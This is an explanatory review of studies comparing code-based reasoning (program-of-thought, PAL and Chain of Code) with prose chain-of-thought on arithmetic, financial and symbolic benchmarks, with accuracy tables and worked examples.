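# Accuracy gains from program-of-thought reasoning over prose chain-of-thought

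## Prose reasoning, program reasoning and how a gain is measured

A language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and one is added to the text. This process doesn't include a calculator, so when a model writes "25 × 8 = 200", it predicts the digits of 200 the same way it predicts the words around them. These predictions tend to be right for short sums with small numbers, but they become less reliable as the numbers get longer or the steps more numerous.

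A model can answer a mathematical question directly or write out steps first. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) calls these steps a chain of thought. In prose chain-of-thought (CoT), the steps are in ordinary language and the model does every calculation itself. PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), solved 17.9% of the school word problems in a test called GSM8K when it answered directly and 56.9% when it wrote out steps. Wei and colleagues also tested whether extra length alone could explain such gains. For LaMDA, another Google model, writing out steps raised accuracy on the same test from 6.5% to 14.3%. Replacing the steps with a row of dots gave 6.4%, and putting them after the answer gave 6.1%. So the model seems to need to write out intermediate results before it answers.

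Program-of-thought (PoT) reasoning keeps the steps but moves the calculation out of the model. The model writes its reasoning as a short program, usually in Python, and an interpreter, which is software outside the model, runs it exactly as written to produce the answer. Two groups proposed this in the same month. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2022) named it in *Program of Thoughts Prompting*, and Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022) described a nearly identical method, the program-aided language model (PAL), in *PAL*. In the basic version of each, the interpreter runs once, after the model has finished writing, so the survey *Code to Think, Think to Code* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) classifies both as "single execution". Gao and colleagues pointed out that one could also run a program piece by piece and feed each result back to the model. Researchers now use the term tool-integrated reasoning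 for systems that alternate between prose and code in this way.

The comparison matters to people who want to read a model's reasoning, for instance to find where it went wrong. They may ask for plain prose. Wei and colleagues called such reasoning an "interpretable window" on a model's behaviour, but conceded that the computation behind an answer remains an open question. The accuracy gap between prose and code shows how much accuracy these readers could lose by asking for prose.

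### The bakery problem

Gao and colleagues illustrate their method with a word problem about a bakery. The bakery makes 200 loaves, sells 93 in the morning and 39 in the afternoon, and gets back 6 unsold loaves from a grocery store. The question is how many loaves it has left.

The prose answer in the paper adds 93 and 39 to get 132, then computes 200 − 132 − 6 and arrives at 62. The program that Gao and colleagues print beside it comes to this, with the comments removed and the variable names shortened:

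```
baked = 200
sold = 93 + 39
returned = 6
answer = baked - sold + returned
```

The interpreter returns 74, which is correct: 68 loaves remained after the sales and 6 came back.

The arithmetic in the prose answer is correct. The model went wrong by subtracting loaves that it should have added, and if it had put the same minus sign into the program, Python would have returned 62. So although the case for PAL rests largely on handing the arithmetic to Python, the interpreter does not explain why the program has a plus sign. A variable named "returned" may help a model keep track of which way the loaves are going, or the two outputs may differ by luck, but one example is not enough to tell.

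### Setting a problem up and carrying it out

To solve a word problem, a model has to turn the text into steps and values, then carry out the steps. In a specification error, the steps or values do not match the problem, so even a perfect calculation gives a wrong answer, as with the bakery's 62. In an execution error, the steps are right but the model carries them out wrongly.

The LaMDA outputs that Wei and colleagues reprint include a clear execution error. In one problem, Dan plants 3 rose bushes with 25 roses each, and every rose has 8 thorns. The model wrote the correct expression, 3 × 25 × 8, but gave its value as 300 instead of 600. An interpreter would have evaluated the same expression correctly.

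Another of these outputs contains both errors. Jill earns $20 an hour as a teacher and $30 an hour as a cheerleading coach. She works 50 weeks a year, teaching for 35 hours and coaching for 15 each week. The model calculated her annual coaching hours as 15 × 30, using her hourly coaching rate instead of the number of weeks, and got 450 instead of 750. It then wrote 20 × 1750 + 30 × 450 and gave the total as $36,500. Python would have returned $48,500 for that expression, which is closer to Jill's actual salary of $57,500 but still wrong.

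An interpreter therefore guards against execution errors but does not directly affect specification errors. Writing in code might still raise or lower the number of specification errors a model makes, and that effect has to be measured separately.

Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?*, tested writing an expression separately from calculating its value. In one of their questions, Weng earns $12 an hour and works for 50 minutes. In one version, the model must write the expression 12 × (50/60) without calculating its value. In another, letters replace the numbers and the model must write x × (y/60). In a third, the model is given the numerical expression and must calculate its value, 10. They compared accuracy with and without prose steps for four models of 7 to 32 billion parameters from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. On average,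 the steps added 58.7 points on calculation alone, 17.6 on writing the expression with numbers and 6.7 on writing it with letters.

If this holds more widely, prose and code mostly remove the same errors. Written steps already remove many of the execution errors that a model makes when it answers at once, so the interpreter can only remove the rest. However, the models in the study are small by current standards, and another language model graded the lettered expressions, agreeing with human graders on 94% of a sample of 120.

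The older evidence pointed somewhat the other way. When Wei and colleagues had LaMDA write only an equation instead of prose steps, it solved 5.4% of GSM8K, slightly less than with no steps at all. They concluded that the questions were too hard to translate directly into an equation, which would mean that prose helps set the problem up. Their example is less clear, because the model made both a setup error and an arithmetic error. Mike scores 4 points in his first 20 minutes of ping-pong and 25% more in the next 20. The model wrote 4 + 20 × 0.25 and answered 6. The equation wrongly applies the 25% to the minutes instead of the points, but it happens to equal 9, the correct total. An interpreter would have returned 9, and a test that scores only final answers would have counted this as a success for code despite the misreading.

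### Prompts, decoding and tests

Most early comparisons used few-shot prompting, in which a handful of worked examples precede the question and the model continues the pattern without any change to its parameters. Wei and colleagues wrote eight such examples and used them for most of their arithmetic tests. A researcher can compare prose with code by keeping the example questions and rewriting the solutions as programs. Gao and colleagues did this where earlier prompts existed, and left the final answers out of the code examples because the interpreter would supply them.

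The decoding method also affects accuracy. In greedy decoding, the model always takes the most probable next token, and the researcher scores the single solution that results. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced majority voting under the name self-consistency. With this method, the model picks tokens with some randomness and writes many solutions to the same question, and the researcher scores the most common final answer. With 40 solutions per question, PaLM's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 56.5% to 74.4% without an interpreter. If a study used voting for code but not for prose, the measured gain for code would include a gain that came from sampling.

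Voting probably removes some execution errors too, because an arithmetic slip that produces a different wrong number each time will be outvoted. It won't remove a misreading that the model repeats in most of its solutions. The interpreter therefore probably adds less to voting than to greedy decoding, at least where the arithmetic is easy.

Prose reasoning has changed since 2022, when the prose baseline in these comparisons was usually a few sentences. Newer, reasoning-trained models can write thousands of tokens on one question and go back over their own steps. Developers train these models, mainly by reinforcement learning, to produce long reasoning before they answer. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many problems, and training makes the kinds of output that earn a reward, such as a correct final answer, more likely. Early examples are OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, both of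 which Yang and colleagues singled out in early 2025 for their advances in reasoning.

Five tests come up repeatedly in this literature:

- GSM8K, from Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, has about 8,500 grade-school word problems, and half of the numbers in them lie between 0 and 8.
- AQuA consists of multiple-choice algebra problems, about 250 of them in the part that researchers use for testing.
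- FinQA asks for figures that the model must work out from the text and tables of financial reports, where numbers in the millions are common.
- BIG-Bench Hard is a collection of varied tasks on which earlier models did badly, such as tracking coloured objects, working out dates and counting the vegetables in a list.
- AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a competition paper for strong secondary-school pupils, with 15 questions whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999.

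The size of the numbers affects how much an interpreter can improve accuracy. A model that rarely miscalculates with single digits makes few calculation errors on GSM8K for an interpreter to remove, but it makes more on FinQA, where the numbers are larger.

### Point gain and share of errors removed

The point gain is accuracy with code minus accuracy with prose, in percentage points. The share of errors removed divides the point gain by the prose error rate:

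share of errors removed = (code accuracy − prose accuracy) / (100 − prose accuracy)

The point gain and the share of errors removed can move in opposite directions. Suppose a model scores 60% with prose and 70% with code. The point gain is 10, and since prose left 40% of the questions wrong, code has removed a quarter of the errors. Now suppose a later model scores 95% with prose and 98% with code. The point gain has fallen to 3, but prose left only 5% of the questions wrong, so code has removed 60% of the errors. Higher prose accuracy leaves less room for a point gain, so a smaller gain doesn't necessarily mean that code has become less useful. Chen and colleagues found the same pattern on GSM8K when they went from Codex, OpenAI's code-writing model, to the stronger GPT-4.

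The share of errors removed becomes unstable when few errors remain. On the 30 questions in two AIME papers, a model that misses two with prose and one with code has removed half of its errors, though its score differs by only one question. The share is also a net figure, since code can produce wrong answers to questions that prose got right. If it does this more often than it corrects prose's errors, both measures turn negative.

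Both measures also depend on the prose baseline, which varies between papers. Using the same version of Codex with greedy decoding on GSM8K, Wang and colleagues report a prose accuracy of 60.1%, Wei and colleagues 63.1% and Gao and colleagues 65.6%, although all three drew on the same published worked examples. That 5.5-point spread is nearly as large as the 6.4-point gain from code that Gao and colleagues report on the same test. A gain is therefore much more reliable when one team runs prose and code on the same model, with the same questions and decoding, than when it is pieced together from two papers.

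## Prompting experiments on mathematics, finance and symbolic tasks

The two founding studies of November 2022 used Codex as their main model, and both found it more accurate with code than with prose on every test they ran. Gao and colleagues reused example questions from earlier research where they could, whereas Chen and colleagues wrote new examples for each test and used published scores for several of their prose baselines. Codex is several generations old, so current models may not gain as much.

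### PAL on word problems and symbolic tasks

Gao and colleagues used eight tests of arithmetic word problems and five tasks from BIG-Bench Hard. The penguin task asks about a small table of penguins, and the question may add a row to it. In repeat copy, the model has to follow an instruction such as writing "duck" four times with a "quack" halfway through. The table shows Codex's accuracy on these tasks and on three of the word-problem tests, all with greedy decoding. SVAMP has 1,000 short problems made by varying older ones, and MultiArith has problems that take several steps.

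| Test | Prose (%) | Code (%) | Point gain | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 65.6 | 72.0 | 6.4 | 19% |
| SVAMP | 74.8 | 79.4 | 4.6 | 18% |
| MultiArith | 95.9 | 99.2 | 3.3 | 80% |
| Date understanding | 64.8 | 76.2 | 11.4 | 32% |
| Coloured objects | 86.3 | 95.1 | 8.8 | 64% |
| Penguins | 79.2 | 93.3 | 14.1 | 68% |
| Repeat copy | 68.8 | 90.6 | 21.8 | 70% |
| Object counting | 73.0 | 96.7 | 23.7 | 88% |

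Reasoning in code raised accuracy by 2.7 to 7.0 points on seven ordinary word-problem tests, and by far more on an eighth, a version of GSM8K with much larger numbers. The gains were also larger on the BIG-Bench Hard tasks, although these involve hardly any difficult arithmetic.

One object-counting question lists two potatoes, two onions, a cauliflower, a cabbage and a lettuce alongside some furniture and three fridges, and asks how many vegetables there are. The program stores each vegetable with its quantity and uses Python to add the quantities, giving 7. The model still has to identify which items are vegetables, as it would in prose, but it no longer has to keep a running total. Since code removed 88% of the errors, Codex could probably already identify the vegetables and made most of its mistakes in counting. Writing the items out as a list may also have made the model less likely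 to skip one, in which case some of the gain came from the list rather than from Python's arithmetic.

The coloured-objects task gives some support to that second idea. A typical question describes a row of objects and asks for the colour of the one to the right of the stress ball. As the rows got longer, prose accuracy fell and became erratic, while accuracy with code stayed close to 100%. Gao and colleagues took 20 of these questions and looked for tokens the model had given a low probability. In the prose reasoning, these tokens occurred in numbers in seven questions, in positional terms such as "right-most" in six and in object names in six. In Python the model can refer to the last object in any row as `objects[-1]`, which it wrote with high probability, whereas in prose it has to write "the fifth item" for one row and "the third item" for another. Twenty questions are too few to say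 how much this contributed to the 8.8 points.

Some of the symbolic tests are small. Code's 14.1-point gain over prose steps on the penguin task is a difference of 21 questions out of 149, and its 21.8-point gain on repeat copy is a difference of seven out of 32. On repeat copy, Codex did better answering directly (81.3%) than with prose steps. Code beat direct answers by only three questions, so much of its gain over prose comes from the poor prose baseline.

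For the word problems, Gao and colleagues repeated each run with the prompt's examples in three different orders. On GSM8K, the standard deviation was 1.10 points for prose and 0.16 for code. The 6.4-point gain is much larger than this variation, though reordering examples is a milder change than writing new ones.

### PoT and the large gain on financial questions

Chen and colleagues also tested word problems, and added three sets of questions about financial reports. FinQA contains standalone questions, ConvFinQA contains questions from conversations, and TAT-QA contains some questions with numerical answers and others with answers in words. In TabMWP, each word problem comes with a table. The next table gives Codex's accuracy with greedy decoding and with a majority vote over 40 solutions.

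| Test | Prose, greedy (%) | Code, greedy (%) | Point gain | Prose, vote (%) | Code, vote (%) | Point gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 63.1 | 71.6 | 8.5 | 78.0 | 80.0 | 2.0 |
| AQuA | 45.3 | 54.1 | 8.8 | 52.0 | 58.6 | 6.6 |
| SVAMP | 76.4 | 85.2 | 8.8 | 86.8 | 89.1 | 2.3 |
| TabMWP | 65.2 | 73.2 | 8.0 | 75.4 | 81.8 | 6.4 |
| FinQA | 40.4 | 64.5 | 24.1 | 44.4 | 68.1 | 23.7 |
| ConvFinQA | 45.6 | 64.6 | 19.0 | 47.9 | 67.3 | 19.4 |
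| TAT-QA | 61.4 | 69.0 | 7.6 | 63.2 | 70.2 | 7.0 |

The average gain with greedy decoding is about 12 points, the figure given in Chen and colleagues' abstract. This average depends heavily on two tests, FinQA and ConvFinQA. Without them, the average gain over the other five is 8.3 points.

Chen and colleagues attribute the large gains on those two tests to miscalculation with large numbers. Codex's scores without reasoning steps fit this explanation. On GSM8K, it solved 19.7% of the questions without steps. Prose steps added 43.4 points, and code added only another 8.5. On FinQA, it solved 25.6% without steps, prose steps added 14.8 points, and code added another 24.1. Prose steps seem to have been enough for most of the small sums in GSM8K, but they left a lot of miscalculation in FinQA.

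Chen and colleagues accepted prose answers on FinQA that were within 0.1% of the correct value, because a model that works with rounded figures will rarely match an answer to the last decimal. For a correct answer of 2,500,000, anything within 2,500 would count. The 24-point gap remained even with this tolerance.

TAT-QA is also a financial test, but program-of-thought prompting improved accuracy on it no more than on the word problems. This is probably partly because some of its answers are words from the report, and an interpreter does little for questions that need no calculation. Chen and colleagues don't explain the difference.

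### Majority voting

Voting shrank program-of-thought's lead over prose chain-of-thought from 8.5 points to 2.0 on GSM8K and from 8.8 to 2.3 on SVAMP. On GSM8K, the share of prose errors that programs removed fell from 23% to 9%. Gao and colleagues got nearly the same GSM8K result with PAL, which reached 80.4% with 40 solutions against the same 78.0% for prose. These results fit the idea that voting already corrects many mistakes in easy arithmetic.

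Voting barely changed the gap on the financial tests. It raised prose accuracy by only 4.0 points on FinQA, compared with 14.9 on GSM8K. Voting produces the correct answer only if the model reaches it more often than any single wrong answer. If the model miscalculates a division of two seven-digit numbers nearly every time, 40 attempts will mostly produce different wrong answers. The voting results are therefore another reason to think that large numbers were the main problem on FinQA and ConvFinQA.

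On FinQA, generating one program per question gave the right answer 64.5% of the time, compared with 44.4% for a vote over 40 prose solutions. On GSM8K, the vote did better, with 78.0% against 71.6% for the single program.

### Which algebra questions gained

AQuA's gain of 8.8 points is harder to explain by miscalculation, because its numbers are mostly small. When Wei and colleagues used a calculator to correct the arithmetic in Codex's prose reasoning, accuracy on AQuA stayed at 45.3%. Chen and colleagues sorted the questions by hand into eight types and compared prose with code on each. Code helped most on linear and polynomial equations, iterative problems, symbolic problems and combinatorics, while the two methods did about equally well on arithmetic, probability and geometry.

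Arithmetic gained little from program-of-thought, even though the method is meant to move arithmetic from the model to Python. *Reasoning with Large Language Models, a Survey* (Plaat, Wong and colleagues, 2024) reprints a problem from AQuA that shows what else a model can hand over to Python. Two trains running in opposite directions pass a man on the platform in 27 and 17 seconds, and they pass each other in 23 seconds. The task is to find the ratio of their speeds.

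If the speeds are a and b, the trains are 27a and 17b long. As they pass each other they cover their combined length at their combined speed, which gives

27a + 17b = 23(a + b)

so 4a = 6b, and the ratio is 3 to 2. None of the sums is hard. The work lies in finding the equation and then rearranging it. In a PoT program the model can write the equation down and pass it to SymPy, a Python library that does algebra, and so it never has to rearrange anything. The model still has to find the equation itself.

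Program-of-thought prompting helps with iterative problems for a different reason. Chen and colleagues consider a calculation with 50 successive additions. If the model gets each one right 90% of the time, its chance of getting all 50 right is 0.9 to the power of 50, or about 0.5%. A loop of a few lines does the same calculation without error, and the model writes the addition only once.

The breakdown is a rough guide at best. AQuA has 253 test questions, so eight types would average about 32 each, and a single question would move a type's accuracy by about three points. The "code" score also depends partly on a last step in prose, because AQuA is multiple-choice and Chen and colleagues prompted the model again after running the program to pick the closest option. In one of their examples, the program finds that two trains meet after 2.05 hours, and the model then has to convert this into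 a time of day, counting from 11 a.m.

### How well the model has to code

A model that writes poor programs can lose accuracy by switching to code. Gao and colleagues tested this with three text-davinci models, which OpenAI trained mainly for ordinary language. On GSM8K, the oldest model, text-davinci-001, solved 26.5% of the questions in prose and 8.6% with PAL. Text-davinci-002 solved 46.9% in prose and 65.8% with PAL, and text-davinci-003 solved 65.3% in prose and 69.8% with PAL.

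The gain went from −17.9 points to 18.9, then fell to 4.5. Between the first two models, coding ability improved much faster than prose reasoning. Between the second and third, prose improved by 18.4 points and code by 4.0. Three models can't establish a general curve, and OpenAI changed more than one thing between models. Still, the sequence suggests that a model needs a certain level of coding skill before code helps, and that the advantage can shrink once its prose reasoning improves.

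Other results fit the idea of a threshold. Gao and colleagues mention that Google's researchers had earlier tried using PaLM to solve GSM8K in Python and got lower accuracy than with prose. Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Model Selection with Large Language Models for Reasoning*, ran two sizes of Meta's Llama 2 on 600 GSM8K questions. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 15.0% in prose and 13.7% with PAL, while the 13-billion-parameter model scored 29.0% in prose and 33.3% with PAL. The first difference is eight questions and the second is 26, so the smaller model may have done equally well with both methods.

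Training on code isn't enough to clear the threshold. Chen and colleagues tried PoT with two versions of CodeGen, an open 16-billion-parameter model built for writing programs, and the better one solved 12.7% of GSM8K. But Gao and colleagues found that two weaker relatives of Codex gained from PAL in about the same proportion as Codex itself, although their accuracy was lower. The gain seems to depend on how well a model codes compared with how well it reasons in prose, and a weak model may be bad at both.

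### GPT-4 and the disagreement over GSM8K

Chen and colleagues later added results for GPT-4 on four of their tests. The table shows both measures alongside those for Codex with greedy decoding.

| Test | GPT-4, prose (%) | GPT-4, code (%) | Point gain, Codex | Point gain, GPT-4 | Share removed, Codex | Share removed, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 92.0 | 97.2 | 8.5 | 5.2 | 23% | 65% |
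| AQuA | 72.4 | 84.4 | 8.8 | 12.0 | 16% | 43% |
| SVAMP | 97.0 | 97.4 | 8.8 | 0.4 | 37% | 13% |
| FinQA | 58.2 | 74.0 | 24.1 | 15.8 | 40% | 38% |

With GPT-4 instead of Codex, the point gain on GSM8K fell, but the share of errors removed nearly tripled. On AQuA both measures rose. GPT-4 got more than a quarter of the AQuA questions wrong in prose, which left room for a larger gain, and it may also have been better than Codex at turning a problem into equations for SymPy. On FinQA the point gain fell by a third, but the share of errors removed hardly changed. On SVAMP both measures fell, though GPT-4's prose and code results differ by only four answers out of 1,000.

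In the first half of 2023, Zhao and colleagues compared prose with PAL on eight tests, using Codex, ChatGPT (the gpt-3.5-turbo model of that spring) and GPT-4. They confirmed the earlier findings almost exactly for Codex, but the gain from code disappeared for the two newer models. The preceding results alone would suggest the opposite trend, with code becoming more useful as models improved, at least on problems with some algebra.

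| Model | GSM8K, prose (%) | GSM8K, code (%) | Dates, prose (%) | Dates, code (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 64.4 | 71.5 | 64.5 | 77.5 |
| ChatGPT | 80.8 | 79.2 | 69.1 | 68.3 |
| GPT-4 | 94.6 | 94.0 | 90.0 | 88.1 |

Across the eight tests, code outperformed prose on seven with Codex, one with ChatGPT and four with GPT-4. Its earlier 13-point advantage on dates had become a small deficit with GPT-4.

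With ChatGPT, voting widened prose's lead over code on GSM8K, from 1.6 points with greedy decoding to 5.0 with a vote over 15 solutions and 4.9 with a vote over 80. This may be because ChatGPT's mistakes in prose were more often random slips, which a vote can correct, while its mistakes in code were more often misreadings that it repeated across programs. Zhao and colleagues didn't test that explanation.

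Prose and code can solve different questions even when their overall accuracy is nearly the same. Zhao and colleagues calculated that ChatGPT would score 89.4% on GSM8K if someone could always choose the correct solution whenever either method had found one. Code therefore solved 8.6% of the questions after prose had failed on them, and failed on 10.2% that prose had solved. Much of this difference may be chance. When Zhao and colleagues ran prose a second time, with a little randomness in the choice of tokens, the second run solved 7.5% of the questions after the first had failed on them. The number of questions that only code solves is therefore a poor measure of what code contributes, because another attempt in prose would have solved almost as many.

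The two studies disagree most about GPT-4 on GSM8K, where Chen and colleagues report a gain of 5.2 points and Zhao and colleagues a loss of 0.6. Both the prose and the code scores differ. Prose reached 92.0% in the first study and 94.6% in the second, a difference equal to about a third of the first study's prose errors. With so few errors left, the 65% share of errors removed is weak evidence. Comparing the 97.2% for code with the higher prose score lowers that share to 48%, though this mixes two studies and is only a rough check.

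The 97.2% is hard to reconcile with the other results. Zhao and colleagues calculate that always choosing correctly between prose and PAL would have given GPT-4 97.1%, slightly less than PoT achieved alone. The prompts differed, and the versions of GPT-4 may have too. On SVAMP, which should be easier, the two teams' prose scores for GPT-4 are 97.0% and 91.9%.

The gains of 12.0 points on AQuA and 15.8 points on FinQA rest on one study. Zhao and colleagues did not test either dataset, so their work does not contradict these gains. They are more believable than the gain on GSM8K because GPT-4 still made many mistakes on AQuA and FinQA when reasoning in prose, and the questions call for algebra or long calculations.

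GSM8K and SVAMP were nearly saturated by 2023 and can no longer show whether code helps a current model. Zhao and colleagues reached 96.8% on GSM8K by having GPT-4 choose between its own prose and code solutions and then taking a vote. That leaves room for a gain of at most 3.2 points, and some of the remaining questions are likely to be ambiguous or to have wrong answers in the key. Plaat and colleagues expected researchers to move on to harder tests for this reason.

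### Tuned prompts and borrowed baselines

Chen and colleagues generally wrote 10 to 20 worked examples for each test, tried them on a small set of validation questions and kept the best four to eight. They seem not to have tuned the prose prompts this way. Their scores for Codex in prose on GSM8K, AQuA and SVAMP are identical to those Wei and colleagues had published, and their voting scores for prose on the same tests come from the paper that introduced voting. On these tests, they compared tuned code prompts with prose prompts that other people had written earlier and used for many tests at once.

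Gao and colleagues criticised PoT for choosing its examples separately for each test, and said they had reused existing examples in PAL to separate the benefit of the method from the benefit of choosing examples. Comparing the two methods gives a rough idea of how much the choice mattered. On GSM8K, Codex scored 72.0% with PAL and 71.6% with PoT, so the choice made almost no difference there. On SVAMP, it scored 79.4% with PAL and 85.2% with PoT. Because the methods are nearly identical, this 5.8-point difference, which is larger than PAL's entire gain over prose chain-of-thought on SVAMP, probably comes mostly from the examples.

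The accuracy of prose chain-of-thought also depends on the prompt. When Wei and colleagues had different people write the reasoning steps in LaMDA's prompts, its accuracy on GSM8K ranged from 11.1% with a deliberately terse style to 17.6% with the most successful writer. Two of them couldn't write a prose prompt that worked for reversing a list of five items, but a third wrote one that solved the task perfectly. Chen and colleagues might have found a smaller gap between code and prose if they had put as much effort into the prose prompts as they put into the code.

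Tuned examples can't account for all of the gain, though, since PAL gained 6.4 points on GSM8K with example questions taken from earlier work. Chen and colleagues also tested PoT without examples, giving Codex only an instruction and the question, but the result is hard to interpret because they compared it with published prose scores for a different model, GPT-3. On GSM8K, Codex with code reached 57.0% and GPT-3 in prose 40.5%, and the averages over five word-problem tests were 66.1% and 53.7%. But when both models reasoned in prose with worked examples, Codex already led GPT-3 by 16.2 points on GSM8K, almost the same as the 16.5-point difference here. Codex also sometimes wrote all its reasoning as Python comments, which the interpreter ignores, and never produced a program. Chen and colleagues made the # token, which opens a comment, slightly less probable, and they say this improved the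 results greatly. This is also tuning, but much lighter than picking the best examples out of twenty.

The choice of Codex also favoured code, since OpenAI had trained it on programs. With PoT it solved 71.6% of GSM8K, compared with 60.4% for text-davinci-002. Chen and colleagues suspect that later training on written instructions had weakened text-davinci-002's coding. People using an ordinary language model in 2022 could expect lower accuracy than the headline figures, but not necessarily a smaller gain from PoT, since text-davinci-002 was also much worse at prose chain-of-thought.

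The two teams changed both the wording of the reasoning and what executes it when they moved from prose to code, so the headline gains combine the effects of both changes. Better-chosen prompts and models would not separate these effects. They also ran smaller experiments in which they changed one part of the method at a time.

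## Chain of Code and tasks that code can only partly express

A program can calculate the answers to most questions in the preceding tests. Chen and colleagues conjectured that program-of-thought prompting was "not the best option" for commonsense reasoning, though they didn't test this. Python can add up quantities of vegetables, but it has no information about which items are vegetables.

The early methods could partly work around this by having the model pick out the vegetables while it wrote the program, or finish an AQuA answer in prose after the program had run. These workarounds put all the judgement before or after the calculation, which is awkward when a task alternates between the two, such as deciding whether each sentence in an essay is sarcastic and counting the ones that are.

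### Running the lines that Python can't run

*Chain of Code* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2024) has the model make judgements while the program runs. The model first writes the whole program, which may call undefined functions such as `is_sarcastic(sentence)`. The system then tries to run each line in order with Python. If a line runs, the system records the new values of the variables, which make up the program state. If Python reports an error, the model predicts the state after that line from the question, the earlier lines and the state history. The system converts this prediction into Python values for the next line to use. At the end, it reads the answer from a variable called `answer`.

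In one of their examples, someone has an orange, a violin, two peaches, an apple, a pepper and three plums, and the question is how many fruits that makes. With the variable names shortened, the program is:

```
items = {"orange": 1, "violin": 1, "peaches": 2,
         "apple": 1, "pepper": 1, "plum": 3}
total = 0
for item in items:
    fruit = is_fruit(item)
    if fruit:
        total += items[item]
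answer = total
```

Python stores the items, sets the total to 0 and starts the loop with the orange. It can't run the next line, because `is_fruit` doesn't exist, so the model predicts that `fruit` is now True. Python then takes over again and adds 1 to the total. The loop continues like this:

| Item | Value of `fruit`, from the model | Value of `total`, from Python |
|---|---|---|
| orange | True | 1 |
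| violin | False | 1 |
| peaches | True | 3 |
| apple | True | 4 |
| pepper | False | 4 |
| plum | True | 7 |

The answer is 7, but Python would have returned 8 if the model had predicted True for the pepper, which botanists class as a fruit. Chain of Code prevents counting errors, but the total can still be wrong if the model misclassifies an item.

### Results on BIG-Bench Hard

Li and colleagues tested the method on all 23 tasks in BIG-Bench Hard with text-davinci-003, giving the model three worked examples from the same task. They also tested versions that used only Python or only the model to execute the code. In the Python-only version, which is close to PoT and PAL, a program that fails to run counts as a wrong answer. In the model-only versions, the model simulates the whole program and either gives just the final answer or writes out the state after each step.

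| Method | 11 algorithmic tasks (%) | 12 language tasks (%) | All tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 41 | 67 | 55 |
| Prose steps | 71 | 74 | 72 |
| Code, Python only | 80 | 18 | 48 |
| Code, model only, final answer | 50 | 63 | 57 |
| Code, model only, with states | 58 | 68 | 63 |
| Chain of Code | 95 | 74 | 84 |

Chain of Code scored 12 points higher overall than prose chain-of-thought and made 43% fewer errors. The entire gain came from the algorithmic tasks, where it made 83% fewer errors. On the language tasks, the two methods scored the same.

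The Python-only version scored zero on nine of the language tasks because its programs called functions that Python couldn't run. It also scored zero on two algorithmic tasks, logical deduction and navigation. On the other nine algorithmic tasks it averaged 98%, against 99% for full Chain of Code, so the model's predictions added almost nothing there. They mainly helped by letting programs finish on tasks where Python alone would have failed. Without Python, writing in code was worse than writing in prose on both groups of tasks.

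About three quarters of the overall gain comes from five tasks: Boolean expressions, completing sequences of brackets, identifying geometric shapes, multi-step arithmetic and sorting words. Chain of Code averaged 100% on these tasks and prose averaged 61%, while the average gain on the other 18 tasks was about 4 points. Within each of the five tasks, every question needs the same program with different input, so the model could copy the program from the worked examples. The prose examples also laid out a procedure, but the model had to carry it out itself. The five tasks are therefore good evidence that Python removes execution errors, but weak evidence that the model can devise a suitable program.

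Li and colleagues also tested the model with worked examples from other tasks, so that it had to devise its own program. Accuracy fell to 55% with prose and 61% with Chain of Code, which halved the gain to 6 percentage points.

### Adjective order and the tasks where prose stayed ahead

Chain of Code raised accuracy from 64% to 98% on one language task, Hyperbaton, which asks which of two phrases has its adjectives in the correct order, as in "small square grey Japanese cloth shoe". The program in the examples stores the usual English order (opinion, size, age, shape, colour and so on). The model labels each adjective with its type, and Python checks whether the types come in the right order. Prose was ahead by an average of about 3 points on the other 11 language tasks, so the two methods tied overall.

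Hyperbaton also accounts for the whole advantage of line-by-line execution over a simpler version of the method. In the simpler version, Python tries to run the whole program, and if it fails, the model simulates all of it and writes out the states. This version scored 82% overall, 2 points less than the full method, but only 62% on hyperbaton. The two versions have the same average on the other 22 tasks. Alternating between Python and the model seems to matter a lot when a task mixes rules with judgement, but few tasks in BIG-Bench Hard do.

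Prose beat Chain of Code on ten of the 23 tasks. Its largest lead was on "ruin names", where the model has to pick the funny edit of a name. Prose scored 70%, Chain of Code 55% and direct answers 76%, so writing out steps in either form seems to have lowered accuracy. Prose also led by 9 points on dates and on coloured objects, and by 8 on navigation and on questions about causes.

Gao and colleagues had found the reverse on dates and coloured objects, where PAL beat prose chain-of-thought, though they used Codex and different worked examples. Zhao and colleagues found that code's advantage on dates disappeared with newer models.

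The choice of examples might account for some of Chain of Code's lead. Li and colleagues asked three people to write separate prompts for dates, logical deduction, object counting and the penguin table, all tasks that need a new program for each question. The three sets of prompts averaged 77%, 76% and 73% accuracy, and Li and colleagues concluded that the method is robust to changes in the prompt. But Chain of Code had averaged 82% on these tasks with the original prompts and prose chain-of-thought 78.5%, so none of the three new sets would have beaten prose. Accuracy on logical deduction alone ranged from 43% to 64%.

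### Smaller and stronger models

With three smaller OpenAI models, text-ada-001, text-babbage-001 and text-curie-001, Chain of Code outperformed direct answering, while prose chain-of-thought did not. Li and colleagues suggest that structured code is easier for small models to write than prose reasoning. In Gao and colleagues' tests, however, text-davinci-001 did much worse on GSM8K with code than with prose. The results may differ because a weak model can copy a word-sorting program from its examples, whereas each GSM8K question needs its own program.

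The next table compares prose and Chain of Code on larger models. PaLM 2-S* is a version of Google's PaLM 2 tuned for code.

| Model | Prose, same-task examples (%) | Chain of Code (%) | Point gain | Prose, other-task examples (%) | Chain of Code (%) | Point gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2-S* | 61 | 78 | 17 | 47 | 47 | 0 |
| text-davinci-003 | 72 | 84 | 12 | 55 | 61 | 6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 73 | 79 | 6 | 60 | 61 | 1 |
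| GPT-4 | 88 | 91 | 3 | 81 | 84 | 3 |

Chain of Code's gain with GPT-4 was a quarter of its gain with text-davinci-003. Li and colleagues attribute this to GPT-4's prose score, which left little room for improvement, but that explains only part of the drop, because the share of errors removed also fell, from 43% to 25%. GPT-4 may already have been solving most of the algorithmic tasks correctly in prose, leaving mainly language questions that Python can't help with.

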